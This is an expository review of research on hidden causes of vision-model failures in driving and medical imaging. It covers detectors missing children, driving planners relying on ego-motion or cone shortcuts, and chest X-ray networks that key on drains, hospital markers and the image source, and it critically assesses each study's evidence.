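Gannamaneni and colleagues mention the same distinction in an example about dogs. A classifier may do badly on a breed because the breed is small, or because a different camera took most of its pictures. But their own test matches on distance, number of pixels and box area together, which could remove an effect of body size. They do not report how tall figure 9 is. If the simulator placed its figures at random, all of them should have appeared at similar distances and been hidden about equally often, so body size would be the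 obvious difference between them. The network may therefore do badly on figure 9 because the figure is small. It would then be wrong to conclude that the figure is not the cause, but the network would still need more small pedestrians of every kind rather than more copies of figure 9.

It would help to run the comparison twice, with and without matching on the suspected mediator. If the gap remains after matching on distance and visibility but disappears after also matching on pixel count, the figure probably affects the score through size.

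### Predicting errors from many factors at once

Another approach is to record many factors for every object and fit a statistical model that predicts the detector's errors from all of them. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, did this for pedestrians in nuScenes with three camera-based and three lidar-based detectors. The factors included distance, occlusion, speed, posture, district, time of day and readings from the nearest weather station.

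They ranked the factors in three ways. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, measures whether detection steadily improves or worsens as a factor increases. Mutual information also picks up relationships that rise and then fall. Both evaluate each factor separately. For the third ranking, they trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict whether a detector would find a given pedestrian, and calculated how much each factor contributed to the predictions.

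These contributions are Shapley values, which average over every order in which the factors could be added. With only two factors, *A* and *B*, the value for *A* is

$$\varphi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big]$$

where *v* is the forest's prediction when it can use only the factors in the brackets. If *A* and *B* carry the same information, adding *A* after *B* changes nothing, so each receives half the credit.

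All three rankings agreed that distance, the person's apparent size and occlusion mattered most for the camera detectors. The lidar detectors depended more on posture and speed, and were more likely to miss people who were standing, sitting or lying down than people who were moving. Weather had little effect on either kind of detector.

The weather result is weak evidence about bad weather, because the data contain almost none. Visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres, whereas fog means visibility of less than about half a kilometre. Rain never exceeded 3.4 millimetres an hour, and heavy rain starts at about 6. The validation set also has only 150 scenes, each with a single weather reading, so its roughly 6,000 annotated frames provide at most 150 separate observations of the weather.

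The rankings also differed for one of the lidar detectors, PointPillars. When each factor was taken alone, posture, speed and occlusion were most closely linked to its misses, but the random forest gave them little weight and relied on the pedestrian's length, the distance and the location. Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that several models can predict equally well while using the factors differently, and they do not claim their rankings are causal.

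Mediators are also a problem here. A person's apparent size depends on body size and distance, so a forest that includes all three will attribute part of distance's effect to apparent size. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) may have a similar problem with snow. It analyzed five lidar detectors on WADS-3D, a dataset recorded in snow, and found that the number of laser points on an object and its distance accounted for 40% to 50% of the weight in predicting detection, while snowfall intensity accounted for less than 3%. But falling snow can block laser pulses, which would leave fewer points on the object. If so, the number of points is a mediator, and a model that includes it will understate the harm done by snow. Snowfall also correlated only weakly with detection when taken alone, which is better evidence that snow did little harm, but even that could mislead if the heaviest snow fell in scenes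 with nearer objects.

### Swapping backgrounds and editing images

An intervention changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, so it does not depend on a complete list of attributes. The Waterbirds dataset is a large-scale intervention, because Sagawa and colleagues made it by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Their ordinary network did far worse on its worst subgroup than on average. Waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water differ systematically only in their backgrounds, so a difference in accuracy between the two groups shows that the background affects this network's answers.

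The swap doesn't show which part of the background matters, whether colour, texture or bamboo. It also can't measure how much the background matters in natural photographs, because a pasted bird may have a visible outline or be lit from the wrong side.

Darkening an image is an even simpler edit. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, multiplied every pixel in a set of photographs by a factor between 0 and 1 and ran a pedestrian detector on the results. Detection got worse as the images got darker, for people of every skin tone. The people, poses and surroundings were identical at each brightness level, so only the darkening can have caused the drop. The edit doesn't reproduce the headlights, glare and camera noise of real nights.

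In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) use image generators to change the colour, material, size or position of an object in a real photograph, or the weather in the whole scene. In principle, this could settle whether size is a mediator, because an editor can shrink a person without moving them farther away or turning them into a child. They tested 13 segmentation models and found that newer models trained on huge datasets handled changes of size and position no better than older ones with a fixed list of classes.

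Changing only one thing in an image is difficult. Recolouring an object can also alter details around it, and a segmentation network may react to those details. Yin and colleagues call this "edits leakage" and consider it the main problem. Their method keeps the edit inside the object's outline and filters out bad results. One filter uses another segmentation model to exclude damaged regions from scoring. This may also exclude regions that are hard to segment, which would make the tested models look more robust than they are.

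An edit may also fail to make the intended change. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that when a generator was prompted to make a face older, the word "old" could fail where "aged" worked, and that a different description of the original image reversed this. A tester who doesn't check the edited faces could wrongly conclude from a failed edit that age has no effect.

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) keeps the requested object the same and varies its location. A generator painted a robot at random spots on the road in real street photographs, and a detector, Grounding DINO, searched for it. The misses clustered in particular areas, and the paper concludes that location matters more than what the object is. The object's category can't explain the clusters, because it never changed. But location covers several possible causes,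 including distance, road surface and light. The generator also draws a new robot each time, and the robots may be less distinct in some places.

### Replaying a scene in other weather

A simulator can repeat a scene exactly and change only the weather, which is impossible on a real road. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, a paper from Bosch, recorded the position of every vehicle and pedestrian in the CARLA simulator and replayed the scenes in fog, in rain and at night. It used the images for training and reported no comparison of a detector's scores on the matched scenes.

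Vassilev and colleagues tested detectors on repeated scenes in which a simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 miles an hour. Cloud, rain, fog and the height and direction of the sun each had three settings, and the sign had four levels of occlusion, including none. Running every combination took 3<sup>5</sup> × 4 = 972 approaches. Each level of fog therefore occurred with exactly the same mix of the other conditions, so differences in those conditions cannot explain a difference between fog levels. As the fog thickened, the confidence of the detector YOLOv8 fell at all four levels of occlusion.

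Single runs need more care because more than one condition can change between them. In good conditions, the average confidence of five detectors passed the required 0.75 well before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it needs to stop. In one run with no rain, cloud or fog, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. Confidence was then close to zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only when the car was within 13.55 metres. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this to the ambulance, which is very likely right, but the sun was also lower than in the base run (23 degrees against 57). Comparing this run with one that had the lower sun but no ambulance would isolate the ambulance's effect.

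A simulator can also help when real photographs give contradictory answers. On FACET, a collection of photographs with skin-tone labels, Pathiraja and colleagues found that their detector did better on people with lighter skin. When they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin-tone label, it did better on people with darker skin by most measures. They suspected that the mix of people in each photograph was distorting the results, so they tested the detector in the CARLA simulator with one type of pedestrian per run. Among figures in similar clothes, skin tone made little difference. This is weak evidence about real people, because a single figure represented each skin tone and only the face and hands were uncovered.

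A replay can only prove what happens in the simulator's version of the world. Pathiraja and colleagues noticed that adding clouds in CARLA darkens the sky but makes the whole scene brighter, so a test of cloudy weather there would get the effect of light backwards. A weather setting can also change several things at once. In the Bosch replays, foggy scenes also had more cloud and a wetness setting of 60 to 100, compared with 0 to 10 in clear weather. If a detector failed in those scenes, either the fog or the wet road could be the cause.

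### Replacing the output of one module

A complete driving system may miss a pedestrian because of a faulty component rather than a property of the scene. Many systems combine cameras and lidar through a chain of modules. One module may use a neural network to find objects in the laser points, another may group neighbouring points into clusters, and others merge and track the results. When the system misses a pedestrian, several modules will have produced wrong outputs, some only because they received wrong inputs.

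*Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that intervenes on a suspected module by replacing its output with the correct list of objects, then reruns the same scene and checks whether the failure disappears. To save time, the method starts where branches of the system join and rules out whole branches, then repeatedly halves the remaining chain of modules. For real faults reported by developers of Autoware, an open-source driving system, this took about three interventions and under five minutes on average. The F1 score for identifying the right modules was 95.4%.

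They also tried it on two failures on the road. In one, the test car failed to perceive a pedestrian about 13 metres ahead, very close to a stationary car. The pedestrian appeared when they corrected the output of the clustering module. In the other, the car missed a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. The cone appeared after they corrected both the neural network that processes the laser points and a module that checks the network's detections.

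An intervention can also rule out a suspected cause. In a simulated scene, a car stopped in front of an uphill ramp as if it were an obstacle. The method ruled out object recognition as the cause. The researchers then found that the planning software was also using unfiltered laser points, in which the ramp looked like an obstacle.

Such a test is strong evidence that correcting a module would have prevented a particular failure, but not that the module was the only cause. When two branches both miss a pedestrian, correcting either one may be enough, and an answer counts as right in the F1 score of 95.4% if it matches any one of the alternatives. When the researchers required every faulty module on every branch, the score for the system that combines camera and lidar fell from 97% to 78%. The method also requires the correct output, which a simulator supplies automatically but which has to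 come from recorded logs on the road. It identifies the faulty module but not the kind of scene in which that module fails, so someone still has to work out that the clustering goes wrong when a person stands close to a car.

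## What hidden causes have been found in driving models?

Researchers have looked for hidden causes in a driving system's detector and in its planner, which chooses the car's path. Pedestrian detectors miss children far more often than adults, most likely because children appear smaller in the camera image. Planners can score well by relying on the car's own speed or angle, which often reflects what a good driver had already decided to do.

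### Why detectors miss children

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, using 8,311 street images from three collections, including BDD100K. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children by hand. The first four detectors in the table find many kinds of object, and the other four specialise in pedestrians. The figures come from a run that used all the children and a random 80% of the adults.

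| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | 14.3% | 44.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| ALFNet | 36.4% | 53.5% |
| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% |
| MGAN | 33.2% | 46.5% |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% |

On average, the detectors missed about 44% of the children and 24% of the adults. The two detectors with the fewest misses overall, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, missed children about five times as often as adults.

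The average gap in miss rate between children and adults was 22.5 percentage points by day and 25.5 at night. But the night images contain only about 70 children, so the margin of error on their miss rate is larger than this 3-point increase. Li and colleagues report that three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer showed a significant age gap in rain, but judging by the miss rates, the rainy images contained only 20 children. The average gap was about 21 points in both wet and dry weather. Contrast doesn't explain the gap either, since the gap was 18 points at low contrast, 21 at medium and 18 at high.

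Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size. They found that children tended to have smaller boxes than adults, and that missed pedestrians tended to have smaller boxes than detected ones. They did not compare children and adults whose boxes were the same size, so other explanations remain possible, such as rarity. Only 3% of the labelled pedestrians are children, and if the share was similar in the training data, the detectors had few examples to learn from. Li and colleagues checked whether the imbalance affected their result by randomly removing adults from the test images until only 20% remained. The gap hardly changed, but this provides no evidence about rarity in training, because removing adults at random from the test images should not change the share of adults that a detector misses.

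Even if size explains the gap, it could be a mediator or a confound in testing, depending on whether the children looked small because of their height or because of their distance from the camera. A person of height *H* at distance *Z* appears about

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

pixels tall, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels.

Li and colleagues left out pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall, which probably hides part of any effect of body height. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 1.75-metre adult would reach that limit at 70 metres and a 1.2-metre child at 48 metres, so the study would include these adults between 48 and 70 metres away but no children of that height. If children and adults were equally spread along the street, the gap between them at equal distances could be larger than the one the study measured.

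Distance is easier to control in a simulator. Pathiraja and colleagues used the same random seeds in all their CARLA runs, so children and adults should have appeared at similar distances. Their detector still did worse on children, both in clear weather and at every level of fog, which suggests that children's smaller size itself makes them harder to detect.

The difference in the detector's confidence between children and adults disappeared for pedestrians close to the car. However, Pathiraja and colleagues seem to have defined "close" by the area of the bounding box, so they were comparing children and adults who both looked large in the image. The result fits the idea that body size matters only because it affects how many pixels a person covers. It is incomplete because the confidence score leaves out pedestrians the detector missed.

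### A skin-tone finding that changed

The evidence on skin tone is much less consistent. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, sorted pedestrians in BDD100K into two groups by skin tone and found that detectors did worse on the darker group. Neither time of day nor occlusion appeared to explain the difference, but the groups may have differed in other ways, such as clothing.

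The first version of Li and colleagues' paper, titled *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*, appeared to confirm the finding. The eight detectors missed 38.6% of dark-skinned people and 31.1% of light-skinned people in BDD100K. But this 7.5-point gap came almost entirely from two detectors. YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed 38.8% of the dark-skinned people, compared with 8.1% and 10.8% of the light-skinned people. The other six detectors had an average gap of 0.2 points.

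A later version put the average gap at 0.4 points. In the current version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, neither YOLOX nor RetinaNet misses more than 5.3% of dark-skinned people at any level of contrast. The other detectors' results changed much less, so the researchers most likely corrected a mistake in how they had scored these two. At medium contrast, all four general detectors now miss light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people. RetinaNet, for example, misses 8.6% of light-skinned people and 4.2% of dark-skinned people. Pathiraja and colleagues still cite the first version as evidence that older detectors miss more people with dark skin.

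These revisions don't refute Wilson and colleagues, who tested different detectors. Li and colleagues considered only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so their results would not show a gap among smaller or more obstructed pedestrians. The attribute search on Cityscapes singled out dark skin, but its skin-tone labels were too unreliable to settle the matter. Engineers should test the detector they use and not assume a gap in either direction.

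A smaller gap between women and men remained after the revisions. In the first version, the detectors missed about 20% of both by day, but 40.1% of women and 36.6% of men at night. Height alone should have produced a gap by day as well, since women are shorter on average. Clothing is another possible explanation. Nobody has yet tested either one, and the night images mostly come from a different collection than the day images.

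### Planning without seeing the traffic

Many recent planners are "end-to-end", meaning that a single network turns camera images into a path. They usually learn by imitating recorded drives. Earlier work had already shown that a planner can score well without responding to the traffic in the images. On nuScenes, a planner with no camera did surprisingly well using little more than the car's speed and a navigation command.

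Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested whether newer benchmarks have the same weakness. They stored the internal representations that DrivoR, a camera-based planner, produced from images of earlier drives. At test time, their version receives no current images. Instead, it retrieves up to ten of these memories, each from a different drive and recorded within 20 metres of the car, and adds where each was recorded. A small network compresses them and passes them to the planner, which the researchers had retrained to use them. The memories can include the road layout and whether a place is usually busy, but not the cars and pedestrians there now.

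The table compares this version with the original planner and with one that received no information about the scene. All three received the car's speed and a navigation command. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between columns.

| Information about the scene | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive | RealEngine, closed loop | RealEngine, added road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 88.2 | 53.8 |
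| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 72.3 | 28.1 |
| None | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 55.1 | 39.2 |

Memory was almost as good as cameras on NAVSIM. The first version of this benchmark simulates the path a model plans for the four seconds after a moment in a real drive. The second version adds a stage that starts from slightly different positions. Replacing the memories with a detailed road map gave 86.6 on the first version and 40.8 on the second, so road layout accounts for much of the score.

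Much of the planner's remaining information comes from the car's own motion. In most of the cases Löwens and colleagues examined where the memory-based planner stopped at a crosswalk or red light, the car was already braking when the test began. The human driver had seen the reason to stop, so the planner only had to continue braking. It also drove more cautiously than the camera version, which helps avoid collisions over four seconds and lowers the progress score only slightly.

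Bench2Drive removes this clue by starting every route from a standstill. It is also a closed-loop test, in which the planner has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. With cameras, DrivoR completed 30.5% of the 220 routes, compared with 9.5% from memory. On the 30 routes built around pedestrians and cyclists, the figures were 36.7% and 3.3%. Even so, the memory-based planner completed all five routes in which a car merges from a highway ramp, because it always slowed down there.

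Closed-loop testing does not by itself make cameras necessary. On HUGSIM-nuScenes, a closed-loop benchmark with mostly straight routes, a planner using memory scored 32.2 and one using cameras scored 36.4. RealEngine's tests with added road users were more demanding. In those tests, a planner using memory did worse than one with no scene information, perhaps because knowing the road layout lets a planner make more progress and so reach obstacles it cannot see. There were only 21 of these tests, so the exact scores matter less than the large drop.

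Löwens and colleagues also tested whether the camera-based planner had memorised the test locations. They removed Pittsburgh from the NAVSIM training data and tested only on Pittsburgh. The score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, so memorised locations are unlikely to explain the planner's performance.

These results reveal a confound in NAVSIM testing. The car's initial motion is correlated with the right answer, so a high score doesn't prove that a planner noticed a pedestrian. The camera-based DrivoR may respond well to traffic, but NAVSIM cannot distinguish it from a planner that cannot see traffic.

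### Shortcuts learned from a flawless driver

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) altered a planner's inputs one at a time to find out which cues it uses. The planner, also called PlanT 2.0, drives in the CARLA simulator and receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds instead of camera images. This makes it easy to move a single car or remove a traffic cone, and it rules out poor vision as a cause of any failure.

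PlanT 2.0 learned from about 500,000 examples of driving by a rule-based program that has access to the simulator's exact data. Its driving score on Bench2Drive was 92.4, compared with 97.0 for the program it imitated. Despite this high score, the altered scenes showed that it relied on several shortcuts.

In one scene, roadworks blocked the car's lane and PlanT 2.0 correctly planned a path around them. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the roadworks to the opposite lane or the side of the road, the planner still swerved. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign in the lane, it failed to react. The planner had evidently learned to swerve when cones were present, whether or not anything blocked its path. Roadworks in the CARLA simulator vary so little that this rule worked in training.

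Another shortcut involved the car's own angle. The researchers placed the car behind an obstacle, where it had to wait for oncoming traffic in the other lane, then rotated it slightly without changing anything else. In all four scenes tested, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car had turned by about 10 to 15 degrees, despite the oncoming traffic. The program that PlanT 2.0 imitated began to turn only when the road was clear, so in the training data a turned car almost always meant that it was safe to go. The planner therefore used the angle, which results from the decision to pull out, as a cue to make that decision. The training data already included slightly rotated cars to discourage this, but they only reduced the problem.

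The speed limit served as a similar cue. PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive the car's current speed, because including it lowered performance in early tests. When the researchers raised the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. They infer that the planner uses a high limit as a sign that the car is moving fast and needs more room to brake. If so, a slow car on a road with a high limit might brake too little.

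PlanT 2.0 also failed when the timing of an event differed from training. In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the planner's car. The planner slowed down as it approached, but when the researchers placed it less than 6 metres from the other car, it planned to drive on at 36 km/h. In training, the parked car had always pulled out earlier, so the planner had no examples of waiting at such a short distance.

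Each test changed one thing, so the evidence that these cues affect the plan is strong, but the explanation of how the planner learned them is less certain. Gerstenecker and colleagues propose training on more varied obstacles and less predictable driving, but they did not retrain the planner to see whether this would remove the shortcuts. They also expect camera-based planners trained on the same data to behave similarly, but they did not test this.

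### Road users that should not matter

Camera-based planners are harder to test in this way because removing a car from an image can leave other traces. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by intervening inside the network. The method works on planners that first convert the images into a list of detected road users. It deletes one road user from the list, recalculates the path and records how far the path moves (*r<sub>i</sub>*).

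It then estimates whether that road user could physically affect the car:

$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

Here *c* is the detector's confidence, π is the overlap with the car's path, τ rises as a collision gets closer in time, and ω is a weight for the type of road user. A parked car well to the side gets a value near zero. For a single image, the final score is

$$\text{PCR}_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}\,(1 - \rho_i)$$

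The method flags a road user if this score is above 0.5, which means that the planner relies heavily on a road user that seems physically irrelevant. For example, it flags a parked car whose effect is 90% of the largest in the image and whose ρ is 0.05, because the car scores 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. It never flags a road user with a ρ of 0.6 or more.

Guo and colleagues tested SparseDrive, a published planner, by deleting road users from 81 moments in nuScenes. Deleting a relevant road user changed the planned path about nine times as much, on average, as deleting an irrelevant one, which suggests that SparseDrive mostly responds to relevant road users. However, the most influential irrelevant road user in each image had an average effect of 0.048, slightly more than the 0.046 for an average relevant one. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence of occasional but severe reliance on spurious cues.

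That comparison exaggerates the problem because it is between a maximum and an average. Each image had around 40 irrelevant road users, and the largest of 40 effects will usually be far above their average even if the differences are mostly noise. The score also divides every effect by the largest one in the same image, so some road user always gets a score of 1, however little it moves the path. The 81 images contained only 64 clearly relevant road users, so at least 17 images had none. In those images, the method will flag the most influential road user whenever its ρ is below 0.5.

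The physical rule can also be wrong about relevance. It gives a low value to a person standing at the kerb, because they are outside the car's path and not moving, but a careful driver might slow down for them. The same is true of a parked car about to pull out.

Guo and colleagues then deleted all the flagged road users and measured the planner again. Its average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They conclude that this distance, a common measure of planning quality, does not show whether a planner relies on spurious cues. That may be true, but the distance would also rise slightly if a few of the deleted road users mattered. Their own stability measure improved only from 0.887 to 0.896. On real images, this measure tests whether the path changes when irrelevant road users are removed. The method had already deleted some of them, so part of the improvement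 is automatic.

The method did much better on artificial scenes in which the researchers had planted the shortcuts, such as braking for mailboxes. It found them with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for a method that used only influence. The planted objects were mostly stationary and off the road, which suits the physical rule, so the result shows that the calculation works when that rule is right.

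Some newer driving models explain their decisions in words, but these explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained such models on accident videos to consider what would have prevented the accident before choosing an action. They then masked objects in the videos. People changed their decisions only when the masked object was a cause of the accident, but the models changed theirs about equally often whether or not it was a cause.

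The training mainly made the models more cautious. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, chose to stop in 45.7% of the cases that required it, up from 21.7% without this reasoning. But its accuracy when it should have kept going fell from 59.3% to 45.1%. A developer who looked only at dangerous scenes would see a large improvement and might credit it to better reasoning.

### The crash in Tempe

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian at night in Tempe, Arizona. Darkness may have contributed, but the car did detect the person. According to an account quoted by Pathiraja and colleagues, the software classified the person first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and each time predicted a different path for them.

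This sequence suggests that the failure came after the sensors had detected the person. A planner has little basis for avoiding someone whose predicted path keeps changing. Better headlights or a more sensitive camera might not have helped, although darkness may still have made the person harder to classify. Replaying the recording with the correct label from the start would test whether the changing labels were enough to prevent the car from braking in time.

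## What hidden causes have been found in medical scans and everyday photographs?

In medical imaging, the best-documented hidden causes are traces of routine hospital practice, such as a tube already in the patient's chest or a marker that one hospital's staff place on their X-rays. *Beyond Metadata* lists both among the usual causes of subgroup failures. In everyday photographs, the suspected causes are more often properties of the object itself, such as an unusual texture. The evidence for these causes is weaker, because researchers have mostly counted errors and seldom tested the effect of changing one factor at a time.

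### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. A network trained on it detected collapsed lungs with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.87. This overall figure doesn't show how well the network detects collapsed lungs in the patients who most need a diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the network was worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, the usual treatment. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed patients had no drain, so he labelled the test set by whether one was present. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four in five patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found the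 problem. Missing the untreated cases matters more because they can be fatal, while treated ones are usually harmless.

The researchers called the general problem of unlabelled failing subgroups "hidden stratification". They also tried to expose it by listing the subgroups in advance. A network for hip fractures had an almost perfect AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. They also tried clustering the network's embeddings, as GEORGE later did. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the cluster with more errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with fewer. This simple algorithm could therefore have led the radiologist to the same X-rays, although it failed to separate the known subgroups of bone X-rays.

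The evidence that the network relies on the drain is good but indirect, because the researchers did not erase drains from X-rays and rerun the network. Doctors often leave a small lung collapse undrained, and a small collapse is harder to see, so part of the gap may exist because the undrained cases are harder. But a working drain lets the lung expand again, which should make treated cases harder to recognise. The network's higher score on treated cases is therefore difficult to explain unless it uses the drain.

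### Pneumonia models that recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had already warned that such a model might miss emergency patients because they had no tube yet. Their experiments tested the broader assumption that a network doing well on new X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on will also do well at others.

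A pneumonia network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each training source separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that used only the source of each X-ray, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one, had an AUC of 0.861. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates was artificial, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

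A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. These tokens are a visible cue, like the copyright tag on horse pictures, but covering them would not have hidden the hospital, because in an average NIH X-ray about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Scanner settings and image compression may leave traces almost everywhere in the image.

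The same problem can arise within one hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one manufacturer's scanners stored images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference in scanners only after looking through the images by hand.

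Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network relied on which hospital a scan came from by assembling five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the sources changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
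| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. The more the rates differed, the better it scored at those hospitals. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue, because the researchers directly controlled the strength of the correlation.

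There is less evidence that the shortcut made the network worse elsewhere. The Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 0.09. In the main experiment, the network trained on both sources scored slightly higher in Indiana than networks trained on only Mount Sinai data (0.756) or only NIH data (0.725). The clearest harm was that the test made the network look far better than it was.

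### COVID-19 models with two sources of images

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset by combining 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with negatives from ChestX-ray14. Their network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

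They then trained on the Spanish images instead, expecting less trouble because the positives and negatives came from one region. These networks also did well on their own data and poorly on the other dataset. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks tested with stricter labels, which counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The drop was therefore unlikely to come from the choice of network or from patients whose lungs looked normal.

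Heatmaps highlighted side markers, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm, as well as the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generator to make COVID-19-negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. The generator changed the haziness of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease, but often changed the markers and borders too.

The strongest evidence came from editing the X-rays. When the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they usually appeared in the positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about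 700. These edits show that the marker and the position of the shoulders can change the prediction, but the researchers edited too few images to show how often these features determine it.

Testing at another hospital may not reveal every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a model that relied on these might keep some of its score there. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. The practical harm was probably small. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave said that such models were rarely, if ever, used clinically.

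Later work suggests that careful data collection helps prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test a dataset for particular shortcuts. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, shares its name with the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positives. DeGrave and colleagues took their negatives from a separate collection, which may have introduced the confound. A test for sharpness and contrast could also miss a side marker.

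### Searching for hidden groups of patients

Developers of medical models commonly check performance by age, sex and ethnicity, assuming that these divisions will expose the important failures. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares such checks with a simplified version of Domino that does not use the true diagnoses, so a hospital can apply it to new patients. The researchers applied it to a classifier for enlarged hearts on CheXpertPlus, a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, and also used it on SLICE-3D, a collection of skin lesion images.

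On the X-rays, the method consistently found subgroups with accuracy below 60%, while most subgroups were near 90%. On the skin lesions, it found a subgroup of 738 images with 5% accuracy. The subgroups did not match sex or age well in either dataset, but those in the skin data matched the colour and area of the lesion.

In October 2026, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues published a fuller study of the X-rays, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. It divided 22,281 test images into 15 subgroups and compared them with the hospital's records.

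| Division of the patients | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.87 (women) | 0.88 (men) |
| Age | 0.84 (over 60) | 0.91 (under 60) |
| Race | 0.83 (Black) | 0.87 (White) |
| All recorded attributes | 0.80 (fluid in the lungs) | 0.95 (collapsed lung) |
| Discovered subgroups | 0.61 | 0.92 |

The accuracy gap is much larger among the discovered subgroups than between groups defined by age or sex, mostly because of one subgroup. In that subgroup, the classifier diagnosed an enlarged heart in almost everyone, including 98% of the patients without one. Because the search sorts images partly by the model's prediction, it can collect the images that the model classified as positive. The accuracy of such a subgroup is the share of positive diagnoses that are right. A hospital would want to know that figure, but it does not describe a type of patient. Without this subgroup,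 accuracy ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, a spread about as wide as that of the recorded attributes.

The skin subgroup with 5% accuracy probably has the same cause. Only 17 of its 738 lesions were malignant, so the model must have classified at least 680 harmless lesions as malignant.

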